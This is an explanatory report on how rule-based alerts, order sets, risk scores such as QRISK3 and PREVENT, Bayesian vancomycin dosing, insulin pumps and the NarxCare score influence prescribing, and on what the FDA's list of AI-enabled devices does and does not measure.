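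Outside hospitals, almost 90% of American clinics have adopted EHRs, according to Co and colleagues, and ONC's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008-2024* describes adoption as nearly ubiquitous among office-based physicians by 2024. In England, many general practices run prescribing-advice programs such as OptimiseRx and ScriptSwitch alongside the patient's record. When the GP picks a drug, the program can suggest a safer or cheaper one. Local NHS medicines teams help decide which suggestions appear, so the same prescription can trigger a message in one area but not in another.

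### How the software produces an interaction alert

The medication list of the woman on warfarin records the drug as a code. When her doctor selects trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which also has a code, the EHR checks the two against a medication knowledge base, a commercial database of drugs and rules about them. Co and colleagues studied Wolters Kluwer's Medi-Span, which covers drug interactions, allergies, doses, duplicate drugs, routes such as injection or tablet, and conflicts with the patient's diagnoses, age or pregnancy.

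If the knowledge base lists the drug pair, it also grades the interaction by how severe it is, how well it is documented, and how the doctor should manage it. The hospital can then set a minimum for each grade. If it shows only severe interactions, for example, doctors will get no warning about a moderate one. The hospital can also reclassify a single pair from severe to moderate, which may turn off the warning for that pair.

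A pair that passes the filter triggers either a pop-up that interrupts the doctor or a note that does not. The doctor cancels the order, changes it, or overrides the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu, and the EHR logs the response. No step requires machine learning. People have made choices at nearly every step, so two hospitals with the same product can show the woman's doctor different warnings.

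An alert's effect seems to depend heavily on how forcefully it interrupts the doctor. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The levels covered different problems, with most dosage errors handled as warnings, for example, so the type of alert can't explain the whole difference. Still, a rule that appears only as a reminder hardly ever gets past the second level of dependence, where the doctor sees the output but doesn't change the order.

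### How often doctors override alerts

The number of alerts varies widely. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals, where 5.1 million medication orders produced 4.4 million alerts. The rate was 38 alerts per 100 outpatient orders and 323 per 100 inpatient orders. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a Korean study, reports a rate of about 10.5 per 100.

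Doctors override most of these alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Most of the data in the review are now more than ten years old, but override rates in newer logs are no lower. At the Saudi hospitals, doctors overrode 95% of alerts and gave no reason for more than a third. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. The alerts concerned 9,111 patients, about 11 alerts each, and more than half were for opioids. Even when the recorded allergy was life-threatening, clinicians overrode 98.5%.

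Narrower rules can achieve much higher acceptance rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a warning about common painkillers for patients with a genetic variant that slows the breakdown of these drugs by the enzyme CYP2C9. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. If the patient had taken such a painkiller before, acceptance fell to 40%, presumably because the doctor saw no harm from the earlier use. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar acceptance rate, 57%, for machine-learning alerts in Taiwan. Those alerts were also selective, appearing on only 2.28% of prescriptions. Acceptance may therefore depend more on how selective an alert is than on whether people or an algorithm wrote its logic.

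A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. In Poly and colleagues' review, "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended" were among the most common reasons for overriding interaction alerts. The woman's doctor might keep the antibiotic, override the alert and order an INR test in three days. In the log, the override would count as a failure of the alert, even though the alert might be the only reason for the test. But a doctor can also click "will monitor" to dismiss the pop-up and then order nothing.

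Researchers judge whether overrides were appropriate by having clinicians or pharmacists compare each one with the patient's chart and the guidelines. The studies in the review rated between 29.4% and 100% of overrides as appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for interaction alerts.

Percentages of "appropriate" overrides from different studies are not really comparable. Two of the reviewed studies covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011, and in both, doctors overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* classed 68.2% of the overrides it sampled as appropriate, but in the other study the figure was 12%. Real differences in medical practice can hardly explain such a wide gap. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with each other, so the gap is probably due to differences in the criteria and the choice of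 alerts.

Alerts are often irrelevant to the patient. Reviewers in the Korean study classed only 7.3% of 382 alerts as clinically relevant, but they had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of a system's alerts were correct in content but many did not matter for the patient. Rules with few conditions can be expected to produce such alerts. For example, a warning that warfarin and an antibiotic interact is true, but of little use to a doctor who has already arranged the extra blood tests.

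### From 1,000 orders to the orders that change

The table estimates how many alerts and overrides would result from 1,000 medication orders, using the alert rates from the Korean and Saudi studies. For the Korean rate, it uses the lowest and highest override rates in Poly and colleagues' review, and for the Saudi rates, the 95% override rate that the two hospitals reported for all alerts together.

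| Alert rate | Override rate | Alerts | Accepted alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean study | 46.2% | 105 | 56 |
| Korean study | 96.2% | 105 | 4 |
| Saudi outpatients | 95% | 380 | 19 |
| Saudi inpatients | 95% | 3,230 | about 160 |

For the Saudi outpatients, 1,000 orders produce 380 alerts, and doctors accept 5% of those, or 19. If each accepted alert led to one change, at most 19 orders changed. The alerts account for fewer changes if some orders had two accepted alerts, or if the doctor or a pharmacist would have caught the problem anyway. If they would have caught a quarter of the 19 (an invented figure), the alerts changed about 14 orders, or 1.4% of the 1,000.

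The 361 overridden alerts may have changed care more often than the accepted ones. If one in ten led the doctor to lower a dose or add a blood test, that would be 36 further changes in care, nearly twice the number of accepted alerts in the log. One in ten is also an invented figure. Researchers could find the real one by checking what doctors ordered in the hours after each override.

The inpatient result is harder to interpret. There were more than three alerts per order, so the 160 accepted alerts could have come from 160 different orders or from far fewer.

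Despite this uncertainty, rules check far more orders than they change. They check most hospital medication orders, but in three of the four rows, doctors accept fewer than six alerts per 100 orders, and in two of those rows fewer than two. A fair comparison of the influence of rules and machine learning would use the same level of dependence for both, rather than comparing every order that a rule has checked with only those that a machine-learning model has changed.

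### Order sets and defaults

An alert responds to a choice the doctor has already made, whereas an order set influences the choice itself. If the set for urinary infections lists two antibiotics and the first is already ticked, the doctor will order the first unless they change the selection. *Electronic Health Record–Based Decision-Making Support in Inpatient Diabetes Management* gives the example of an insulin order set that leads the doctor towards a full regimen of long-acting and mealtime insulin, in line with current guidelines.

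Defaults can have a much larger effect than most alerts. Penn Medicine changed its outpatient order entry so that prescriptions went to the pharmacy as generics unless the doctor ticked a box to require the brand. Generic prescribing rose from about three-quarters of prescriptions to nearly all, though doctors could choose either version both before and after the change. The new default required no prediction about the patient, and an alert log would not have recorded it.

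Doctors rarely have strong views about a drug's brand, so changing the brand is easier than changing the treatment. They would probably resist a default for a different antibiotic more. Still, the case suggests that a simple default can change far more prescriptions than a sophisticated model whose advice doctors have to look up.

The share of all orders that comes from order sets is hard to find. *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians* reports that doctors in one group of hospitals used order sets 267,253 times in 2019 and 335,066 times in 2021, a rise of 25%. But each use can place one order or several, and the counts leave out orders that doctors placed in other ways. The study of painkiller alerts allows a narrow estimate, since 260 of its 2,361 alerts, or 11%, came from orders in an order set. Clinicians accepted 57% of those alerts, compared with 63% of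 the rest, so they may have been slightly more reluctant to change a drug that the hospital's own list had offered.

Many doctors don't use the order sets they have. In *Effectiveness of a standardized electronic admission order set*, a study of patients admitted with flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, only 47% of admitting physicians used the set. Patients whose doctors used it went home 1.15 days sooner, yet the average stay did not fall after the hospital introduced it. If the set had saved 1.15 days for about half the patients, the average should have dropped by roughly half a day. Perhaps doctors used it mainly for simpler cases, or the study was too small to detect the drop.

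Other decision support that doctors have to choose to use has the same problem. Bosetti and colleagues cite a review that found an overall uptake of 34.2% for decision support, though only about one in eight studies reported uptake.

### Dangerous orders that the software misses

An alert log records the warnings that appeared, but not those that should have appeared and didn't. The Leapfrog test measures some of these missed warnings. The hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its live EHR, with ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. Clinicians then enter a set of dangerous orders and record any advice they get. The score is the number of orders that produced a correct warning, divided by the number that the system allowed them to place. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* used results from 2009 to 2018. The average score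 rose from 53.9% to 65.6% over that period, according to *EHRs have slightly increased safety performance over the last decade* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Co and colleagues report that recent scores average about 75%, so hospitals still miss about a quarter of the dangerous orders in the test. Even so, 90% of hospitals meet Leapfrog's standard, because it requires them to catch only 60%.

The rules are weakest where they need more information about the patient. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) found that 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018 caught an average of 98% of allergy problems and 78% of drug interactions, but only 32% of drugs that were unsafe for the patient's diagnosis.

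Missing rules are not the main reason for this. Co and colleagues ran the test on Medi-Span as supplied, with every alert switched on, and compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used it in 2018.

| Type of dangerous order | Medi-Span at factory settings | Average hospital using it |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Excessive daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
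| Unsafe for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsafe for the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

Two of the study's five authors work for Wolters Kluwer. The comparison also favors the product, because a hospital that switched on every alert would overwhelm its doctors with warnings. Still, it shows that much of the gap arises after the hospital buys the rules. Some of the gap may come from a sensible decision to show fewer alerts, but in every category at least one hospital scored 0%, including for orders that could kill the patient.

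The EHR supplier explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. However, hospitals using Epic were far more likely than others to have predictive AI. Suppliers seem to strongly influence whether a hospital has AI models but have little effect on how well its drug rules work. Scores can differ widely even among hospitals in the same system with the same EHR and knowledge base. In the 2024 test, scores in one system of 16 hospitals ranged from 26% to 89%.

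Hospitals with higher scores may provide safer care, but the difference is probably smaller than one study suggests. Co and colleagues cite that study, in which each 5% increase in the score was associated with 43% less preventable harm from drugs. If this pattern held over larger differences, four such increases would prevent almost 90% of the harm. That is hard to believe, and hospitals with high scores probably also differ from the others in staffing and many other ways.

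### When a rule stops working

A low score can result from a fault as well as from a decision. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a reminder for doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The reminder stopped working properly after somebody changed the drug's internal code in another system. The rule's medical content was still correct, but it used the old code and so no longer matched the drug.

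Such faults are easy to miss because doctors complain about wrong alerts but rarely notice when an alert is missing. At the same hospital, an error in an outside drug classification made the software recommend drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking such a drug.

Missing data can have the same effect as a broken rule. Medi-Span can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but Co and colleagues write that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in the record. If the record doesn't show that a patient is pregnant, the rule can't trigger a warning. The knowledge base can also have gaps. Medi-Span scored only 50% on wrong routes because its editors had left out some unlikely cases, which the company is now adding.

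A rule gives the same output for the same input, but the inputs, codes and local settings all change. The hospital therefore has to keep testing the working system, whether it uses rules or machine learning.

### Renewals under a protocol

Rules have more influence over some routine renewals. In many American clinics, nurses or pharmacists approve repeat prescriptions under a protocol that the doctors have signed in advance. For a patient taking warfarin, the protocol might require an INR between 2 and 3 within the past month, a clinic visit within the past year and no change of dose. The software can check these conditions and mark whether the request meets them. If it does, a nurse approves it. Otherwise, it goes to the patient's doctor.

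In this arrangement, the doctor has approved the protocol but may never see the individual prescription. The nurse can still refuse it, so the rule alone doesn't determine whether a prescription is renewed unless the clinic lets the software send requests that meet its criteria straight to the pharmacy. A count of alerts and overrides would miss these renewals, because a successful one produces no warning. To find them, researchers would have to check who or what signed each prescription.

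### Orders that never reach the log

Alert logs also miss orders that doctors never start because of earlier alerts. After seeing the warning about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole a dozen times, the woman's doctor may choose cephalexin instead. The rule has affected that prescription, but the log contains no alert for it. An effective alert can therefore become rarer over time, and the remaining alerts may go mostly to doctors who have a good reason to override them. The override rate could then rise while prescribing improves.

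Some hospitals leave dangerous options off the order form. Co and colleagues give the example of vincristine, a cancer drug that must not go into the fluid around the spinal cord. Doctors at these hospitals can order it only as an intravenous injection or infusion. The rule controls every vincristine order there but never produces an alert or an override. It may not raise the Leapfrog score either, because orders that the system won't accept don't count towards it.

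## Risk scores and dosing formulas that guide treatment

Interaction alerts and order sets follow rules that people wrote. Doctors also use formulas derived from patient data to start drugs and set doses, though few people call these formulas AI. Some affect treatment more directly than most alerts do. An English GP may offer a patient a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, because their risk score is 11% rather than 9%, and an insulin pump may change a dose without anyone's approval.

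### QRISK3 and the 10% threshold

QRISK3 estimates a person's chance of developing heart disease or having a stroke or mini-stroke in the next ten years. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, fitted it to the records of 7.89 million patients at 981 English general practices and tested it on 2.67 million patients at 328 others. They used a Cox model, a type of regression for the time until an event. Like the bleeding score in the warfarin example, it adds up weighted inputs to get a linear predictor, *LP*, but it turns the sum into a risk differently:

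ten-year risk = 1 − S₀^exp(LP)

Here S₀ is the share of people who would stay free of disease for ten years if every input were zero. Suppose a woman who doesn't smoke has a 5% risk, so her chance of staying well is 0.95. Heavy smoking multiplies the hazard for women by about 2.34 at the average age. If she smoked heavily and nothing else differed, her risk would be 1 − 0.95^2.34, or 11.3%.

QRISK differs from machine-learning models in how much the researchers decided themselves. Dataset size alone doesn't separate them, since QRISK's dataset was larger than those behind many medical machine-learning models. The researchers chose the candidate risk factors and kept a new yes-or-no factor only if it changed the hazard by at least about 10% and was statistically significant. HIV raised the estimated risk by 25% in women and 17% in men, but the effect was not statistically significant, so they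 left it out. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* accordingly calls QRISK a "statistical model".

NICE (2023), which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS in England, revised its advice on risk scores and statins in May 2023. It now tells doctors to offer 20 mg of atorvastatin, a common statin, to people whose QRISK3 score is 10% or more, if lifestyle changes have not worked or are unsuitable. Doctors can also prescribe it to people who score below 10% if the patient wants a statin or the score may underestimate their risk. GP software has long included the previous version, QRISK2, and can calculate a score from data already in the patient's record.

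When treatment depends on a threshold, small differences between formulas can change the advice. The QRISK3 paper gives the example of a 44-year-old man who smokes heavily and has migraines. His risk was 9.2% with the variables in QRISK2 and 11% once the formula included migraine, so only the newer version would put him above the 10% threshold at which a GP would offer a statin. Such cases are uncommon. When Hippisley-Cox and colleagues added the new risk factors (other than blood-pressure variability), 11,554 patients in the test group moved above 10% and 10,948 moved below it, together 0.8% of the group.

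QRISK3 ranks patients' risk of cardiovascular disease well overall. When two women are compared, it gives the higher risk to the one who develops the disease earlier about 88% of the time. The wide age range, from 25 to 84, makes this ranking easier because older people are generally at higher risk. Among women with type 2 diabetes, the figure was only 70%. NICE's committee concluded that no such tool is very good at predicting who will have a cardiovascular event, but that the estimates still help with decisions about prevention.

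Risk scores help because a patient at higher risk has more to gain from the same drug. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports NICE's estimate that if 1,000 people with a ten-year risk of 5% take a statin, about 20 of them avoid heart disease or a stroke. At a risk of 10% the number is 40, and at 20% it is 70. The model estimates the risk, but a committee decided that helping 40 in 1,000 was enough to justify offering statins routinely.

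### One patient's PREVENT score

American guidelines use the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023. One predicts atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), meaning heart attacks and strokes from clogged arteries. Another predicts total cardiovascular disease, which also includes heart failure. Both turn a weighted sum, *x*, into a probability with the same logistic formula as the bleeding score.

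MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, lists all the coefficients, so anyone can work out a score by hand. One invented example is a 60-year-old man who doesn't smoke, has no diabetes and takes no drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. His total cholesterol is 5.3 mmol/L, his HDL ("good") cholesterol is 1.3 mmol/L and his systolic blood pressure is 134. His estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function, is 90.

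The equation first rescales these values. His age becomes (60 − 55)/10 = 0.5, his cholesterol 5.3 − 1.3 − 3.5 = 0.5, and his blood pressure (134 − 130)/20 = 0.2. The remaining terms are zero for him. For ASCVD in men, that leaves:

x = −3.501 + 0.710(0.5) + 0.166(0.5) + 0.324(0.2) − 0.030(0.5)(0.5) − 0.093(0.5)(0.2) = −3.015

The last two terms make cholesterol and blood pressure count for slightly less as he gets older. His ASCVD risk is 1 / (1 + e^3.015), or 4.7%. The equation for total cardiovascular disease has the same form with different coefficients and gives 7.1%.

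If he returns at 62 with identical test results, the two figures are 5.3% and 8.2%. Both have now crossed a treatment threshold. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the 2026 American cholesterol guideline as follows:

| Ten-year ASCVD risk | Advice on statins |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Usually lifestyle only; a statin is reasonable at ages 30–59 if LDL ("bad") cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL or 30-year risk is at least 10% |
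| 3% to below 5% | Consider a moderate-intensity statin after discussion |
| 5% to below 10% | Start a statin of at least moderate intensity |
| 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

At 60 the man is in the "consider" group, and at 62 the guideline recommends that he start treatment. The 2025 American blood-pressure guideline uses the other equation, with a threshold of 7.5%. For someone with mildly raised blood pressure like his, a risk above that threshold is a reason to start a drug promptly instead of first trying lifestyle changes for some months.

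Only his age has changed between the two visits, and age is generally the largest factor in these scores. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, calculated that a man with average test results reaches the 7.5% threshold at 63 and a woman at 68. A hand-written rule based only on age and sex would therefore pick out many of the same people. But it would miss younger patients with several risk factors, such as a man with diabetes and moderate kidney disease, who reaches 7.5% at 36 by the same calculations.

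Some patients qualify for a statin without a risk score. R Documentation's *estimate_risk*, the manual for a program that runs the equations, gives the example of a 50-year-old woman with diabetes and an ASCVD risk of 9.2%. At her age, diabetes is normally enough for the American guidelines to recommend a statin.

### How many people the thresholds affect

Doctors can run these equations on a website or in the EHR. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup and Risk Thresholds* also mentions electronic reminders to prescribe statins to eligible patients. In such a reminder, a regression supplies the risk estimate and a hand-written rule compares it with the threshold, so it would look like any other rule in an alert log.

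The choice of threshold can matter about as much as the equation. PREVENT's risk estimates are usually 40% to 50% lower than those of the formula it replaced, according to MDCalc. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) applied both formulas to survey data representing 180 million adults. Switching to PREVENT while keeping the old 7.5% threshold would have reduced the number of adults taking or recommended a statin by 10.4 million. Lowering the threshold to 5% brought back 7.4 million, so the net reduction was 3.0 million.

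Those figures cover only the guideline's stronger recommendations. When Diao and colleagues included patients for whom a statin is "reasonable", the total rose by 20.8 million, mostly because the guideline now also uses 30-year risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports nearly 25 million more eligible adults, based on a somewhat different sample. With the same equations, the number of adults recommended a statin can fall by three million or rise by over 20 million, depending on whether the weaker recommendations are counted.

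By the wider count, 59.4% of adults aged 30 to 79 were taking or eligible for a statin, but only 21.9% were taking one.

### Updating a vancomycin dose from a blood test

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for serious infections with resistant bacteria such as MRSA. Too little may fail to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. The kidneys clear the drug from the blood at very different rates in different patients, so a standard dose is often wrong.

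Hospitals increasingly aim for a certain total exposure over 24 hours. This is the area under the curve (AUC) of the drug's concentration in the blood, and at a steady state it depends on only two numbers:

AUC = daily dose / clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug each hour. If a patient gets 2,000 mg a day and clears 4 litres an hour, the exposure is 2,000 / 4 = 500 mg·h/L, the middle of the recommended range of 400 to 600. This range assumes that the bacteria have the usual sensitivity to the drug.

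Before the first blood test for vancomycin, dosing software estimates how quickly the patient clears the drug. It uses a population model fitted to many earlier patients, along with details such as the patient's age, weight and kidney function. Suppose the estimate is 4 L/h, but a blood sample the next day contains more vancomycin than expected. This suggests that the patient's clearance is lower than 4 L/h.

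The software combines the two pieces of evidence with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising an estimate in the light of new data. Say the blood level alone would imply a clearance of 2.5 L/h. The level could mislead, for example because a nurse took the sample late, so the program doesn't simply adopt that figure. It weights each estimate by its precision. If the blood level deserves twice as much weight as the population estimate, the new clearance is (4 + 2 × 2.5) / 3 = 3 L/h. (The 2.5 and the weights are invented, and real programs update several quantities at once.)

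At a clearance of 3 L/h, the current dose gives an exposure of 2,000 / 3 = 667, which is above the range. Bringing the exposure back to 500 requires lowering the daily dose to 500 × 3 = 1,500 mg. The program can recommend this change, and a pharmacist or doctor then decides whether to order it.

Guideline Central's *Therapeutic Monitoring Of Vancomycin For Serious Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus Aureus Infections* lists Bayesian software as the preferred way to monitor a patient's exposure to the drug. The alternative is to take two blood samples and calculate exposure directly. *The Significance of Bayesian Pharmacokinetics in Dosing for Critically Ill Patients* explains that the Bayesian method needs only one sample and doesn't require waiting for the drug to reach a steady level, so the hospital can correct a bad dose sooner.

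### How widely hospitals use dosing software

Estimates of dosing software use differ mainly because the surveys had different respondents. In *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software in clinical practice*, 65% of respondents reported using Bayesian software, nearly always for vancomycin. But only 190 people responded, recruited through professional organisations, and most were pharmacists at academic hospitals. The *International survey of antibiotic dosing and monitoring in adult intensive care units* found that only 11% of 535 respondents generally adjusted vancomycin with dosing software, while 57% relied on the treating doctor's judgement. In China, *Is it time to recommend AUC-based vancomycin therapeutic drug monitoring only?* reports that 14 of 131 hospitals monitored exposure by AUC, with or without Bayesian software. The 65%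 figure is therefore probably far too high for hospitals in general.

InsightRX, the leading supplier, reported more than 780 hospital customers and over four million dose recommendations across nearly a million courses of treatment (InsightRX, 2024). It described its platform as using "quantitative methods". Nineteen months later, it announced that its "AI precision dosing software" had reached more than 1,000 hospitals (InsightRX, 2025).

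In between, the company had added a feature that comes closer to machine learning. Several population models exist for vancomycin, and they can give different doses for the same patient. InsightRX described an algorithm that finds similar past patients and selects the model that worked best for them, which resembles the nearest-neighbour method. But the selected model still rests on pharmacology and conventional statistics, and the Bayesian update needs neither a neural network nor boosted trees. A hospital that had used the software since 2020 could reasonably have reported no AI in 2024 and AI in 2026, even if most of the calculation had stayed the same.

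An order reaches the third level of dependence when a pharmacist changes it on the software's advice. It is harder to know how often this happens. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, a systematic review, found a limited but growing literature, mostly on vancomycin, in which pharmacists commonly interpreted the estimates and set the doses. Counting recommendations doesn't measure how often orders change, because some recommendations are to keep the dose the same.

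### Insulin doses that nobody approves one by one

Automated insulin delivery goes further, because the software sets many of the doses. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it in amounts that change from hour to hour. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, a program calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Users of most systems still enter their meals and can ask for extra insulin, but they don't approve each automatic adjustment.

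Medtronic's MiniMed 780G builds on a method that engineers have long used to control temperature and speed, called proportional-integral-derivative control. In its basic form it is:

insulin rate = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

Here *e* is the difference between the glucose reading and the target. The first term responds to how high glucose is now, the second to how long it has been high, and the third to how fast it is rising. The system also accounts for insulin that is still active from earlier doses. A person whose reading is 180 and rising quickly would therefore get more insulin than someone whose reading is 180 and falling.

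Insulet's Omnipod 5 and the British-developed CamAPS FX use model predictive control. Their software uses equations for how insulin affects glucose to predict glucose levels over the next hour or more under different doses. It then finds the sequence of doses that keeps glucose closest to the target without too much risk of a dangerous low. It gives only the first small dose, waits for the next reading and calculates again. Tandem's Control-IQ also predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, then raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin.

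These systems learn from data in a limited sense. The Omnipod 5 revises its baseline from the user's recent total daily insulin at each pod change, about every three days. The MiniMed 780G makes similar updates, and Beta Bionics' iLet starts with only the user's body weight and adapts from there. But engineers wrote the equations and limits, and the software adjusts a few numbers within them. This is closer to the vancomycin update than to a neural network that learns its structure from thousands of patients.

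Insulet and Tandem have each reported several hundred thousand pump users, though some don't use the automated mode. Including users of pumps from Medtronic and smaller makers, the worldwide total is probably over a million. For these users, the dose reaches the highest level of dependence on software, but the choice of drug does not. A clinician prescribed the insulin and the system and usually set some of its starting values.

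### The NarxCare score and opioid prescriptions

NarxCare is the hardest of these tools to classify because its maker, Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), hasn't published the full method. American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and many require doctors to check them before prescribing an opioid. Bamboo Health supplies the software for most of these databases, and in many states a patient's report shows NarxCare scores at the top.

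The company has disclosed the general design. A patient gets separate scores from 000 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions of that type. The other two digits reflect the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the amount of the drug and the overlap between prescriptions, with recent ones counting for more. According to the company's guides, about three-quarters of the patients in the databases score below 200 and about 1% above 650. Another score on the same scale estimates the risk of a fatal accidental overdose. The company describes it as a predictive model, but outsiders don't have the complete formula, so they can't determine whether it is an ordinary regression or something more flexible.

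The main criticism is that these inputs can make ill people look like drug misusers. A patient with cancer or several chronic diseases may see many specialists, and each new prescriber can raise the score. In a 2021 *Wired* article, Maia Szalavitz described a woman with severe endometriosis pain. Her hospital stopped giving her opioids, and her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient. The database had recorded controlled drugs for her two sick dogs under her name. The law professor Jennifer Oliva argued in *Dosing Discrimination* (2022) that regulators had let a secret, inadequately validated score influence treatment, and that the score was likely to disadvantage women, Black patients and people with complex illnesses.

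The company replies that the scores are meant to prompt a closer look at the patient's history and that doctors should not use them as the sole reason to give or refuse a drug. The reports carry a warning to this effect. Doctors ought to use the scores this way, but the warning doesn't show that they do. A doctor who fears losing a licence over opioids has a strong reason to refuse a patient with a score of 650, and would probably not record the score as the reason. A study of the drugs that patients received would also miss the refusal, because no prescription was written.

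### What happens to the total if these tools count

In the table, the narrow definition of machine learning covers only flexible algorithms such as neural networks, while the wide definition covers any model fitted to patient data, which is roughly what "predictive AI" means in the American hospital surveys.

| Tool | Narrow definition | Wide definition | Highest usual level of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
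| QRISK3 and PREVENT | No | Yes | Changes the order |
| Bayesian vancomycin dosing | No, except perhaps the choice of model | Yes | Changes the order |
| Automated insulin delivery | Mostly no | Arguable | Decides doses |
| NarxCare overdose score | Unknown | Yes | Changes or prevents the order |

Counting risk scores and dosing formulas as machine learning can easily make an estimate of its influence on prescribing several times higher. If neural networks or language models changed 5 of a clinic's 1,000 prescribing decisions, and risk scores or dosing formulas changed another 45, machine learning would have influenced 0.5% of decisions by the narrow definition and 5% by the one that includes scores and formulas. These numbers are invented, but the wider definition would give a much higher figure wherever doctors follow heart-disease guidelines closely and have few newer tools.

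Researchers can't yet do the same calculation with real data, even for statins. In Diao and colleagues' sample, 21.9% of adults, or about 39 million people, took a statin. But 16.9% of adults had diabetes, 8.9% had heart disease or a past stroke, and 5.0% had moderate or severe kidney disease, and most of these people would qualify without a score. Even allowing for people with more than one condition, these three groups could account for most statin users. Many people in them take no statin, so scores must have contributed to a fair number of prescriptions, but the survey doesn't show how many. To find out, researchers would at least need records of the score at the time of each first prescription.

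For insulin, the total also depends on whether the unit is a prescription or a dosing decision. A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 dosing decisions a day, or about 105,000 a year, under a few prescriptions from one clinician. Automated insulin delivery accounts for a tiny share of prescriptions, but a million users would account for more than 100 billion dosing decisions a year. If those decisions were the unit, the share of dosing attributed to machine learning would depend largely on whether a pump's control equations count as machine learning.

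## What regulators clear and what they exempt

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, to sell an insulin pump that sets its own doses, but usually not to supply the rule behind the warfarin warning. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, but the length of that list is a poor measure of how much prescribing depends on AI. Most devices on it analyse images, and US law exempts much of the software that doctors see when they order a drug.

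### The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

Alshahrani (2026) copied the full list of AI-enabled medical devices from the FDA's website in October 2026 and found 1,614 entries, the latest from June of that year (*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). Mesko gives the same total in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

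The FDA authorised 18 such devices in 2016, 114 in 2020, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025, an increase of about 35% a year. It authorised 181 in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the 176 in the same months of 2025, though it often adds devices to the list late.

Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries, or 76%. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, broke down the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025 by the FDA panel that reviewed them:

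| Period | All | Radiology | Cardiovascular | Neurology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 15 (36%) | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 118 (62%) | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 347 (85%) | 34 | 6 | 19 |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 614 (78%) | 62 | 45 | 71 |

Radiology's share has fallen since 2022, but mostly because of newer devices in other fields that have little to do with choosing drugs. According to Alshahrani, these include surgical navigation, sleep apnoea tests and software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy.

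Each entry is for one authorisation, and a newly cleared version of a device gets its own entry, so the 1,614 entries cover about 1,195 different devices. Aidoc, which makes software for reading scans, has 35 entries for six product names. About a quarter of all entries are for ultrasound machines, scanners and other imaging equipment, in which AI typically reduces noise or helps position the patient.

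Some of these devices affect prescribing indirectly. Lee and Youn point out that emergency doctors or neurologists may act on a tool that the radiology panel reviewed. If software finds a blocked artery on a brain scan and alerts the stroke team, the patient may get a clot-dissolving drug sooner. But the list doesn't show how often this happens or which drugs patients then receive.

### Devices that advise on a drug or dose

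Nobody seems to have published a count of the listed devices that advise on a drug or dose. The list has no field for this, only for the date, submission number, device, company, review panel and product code.

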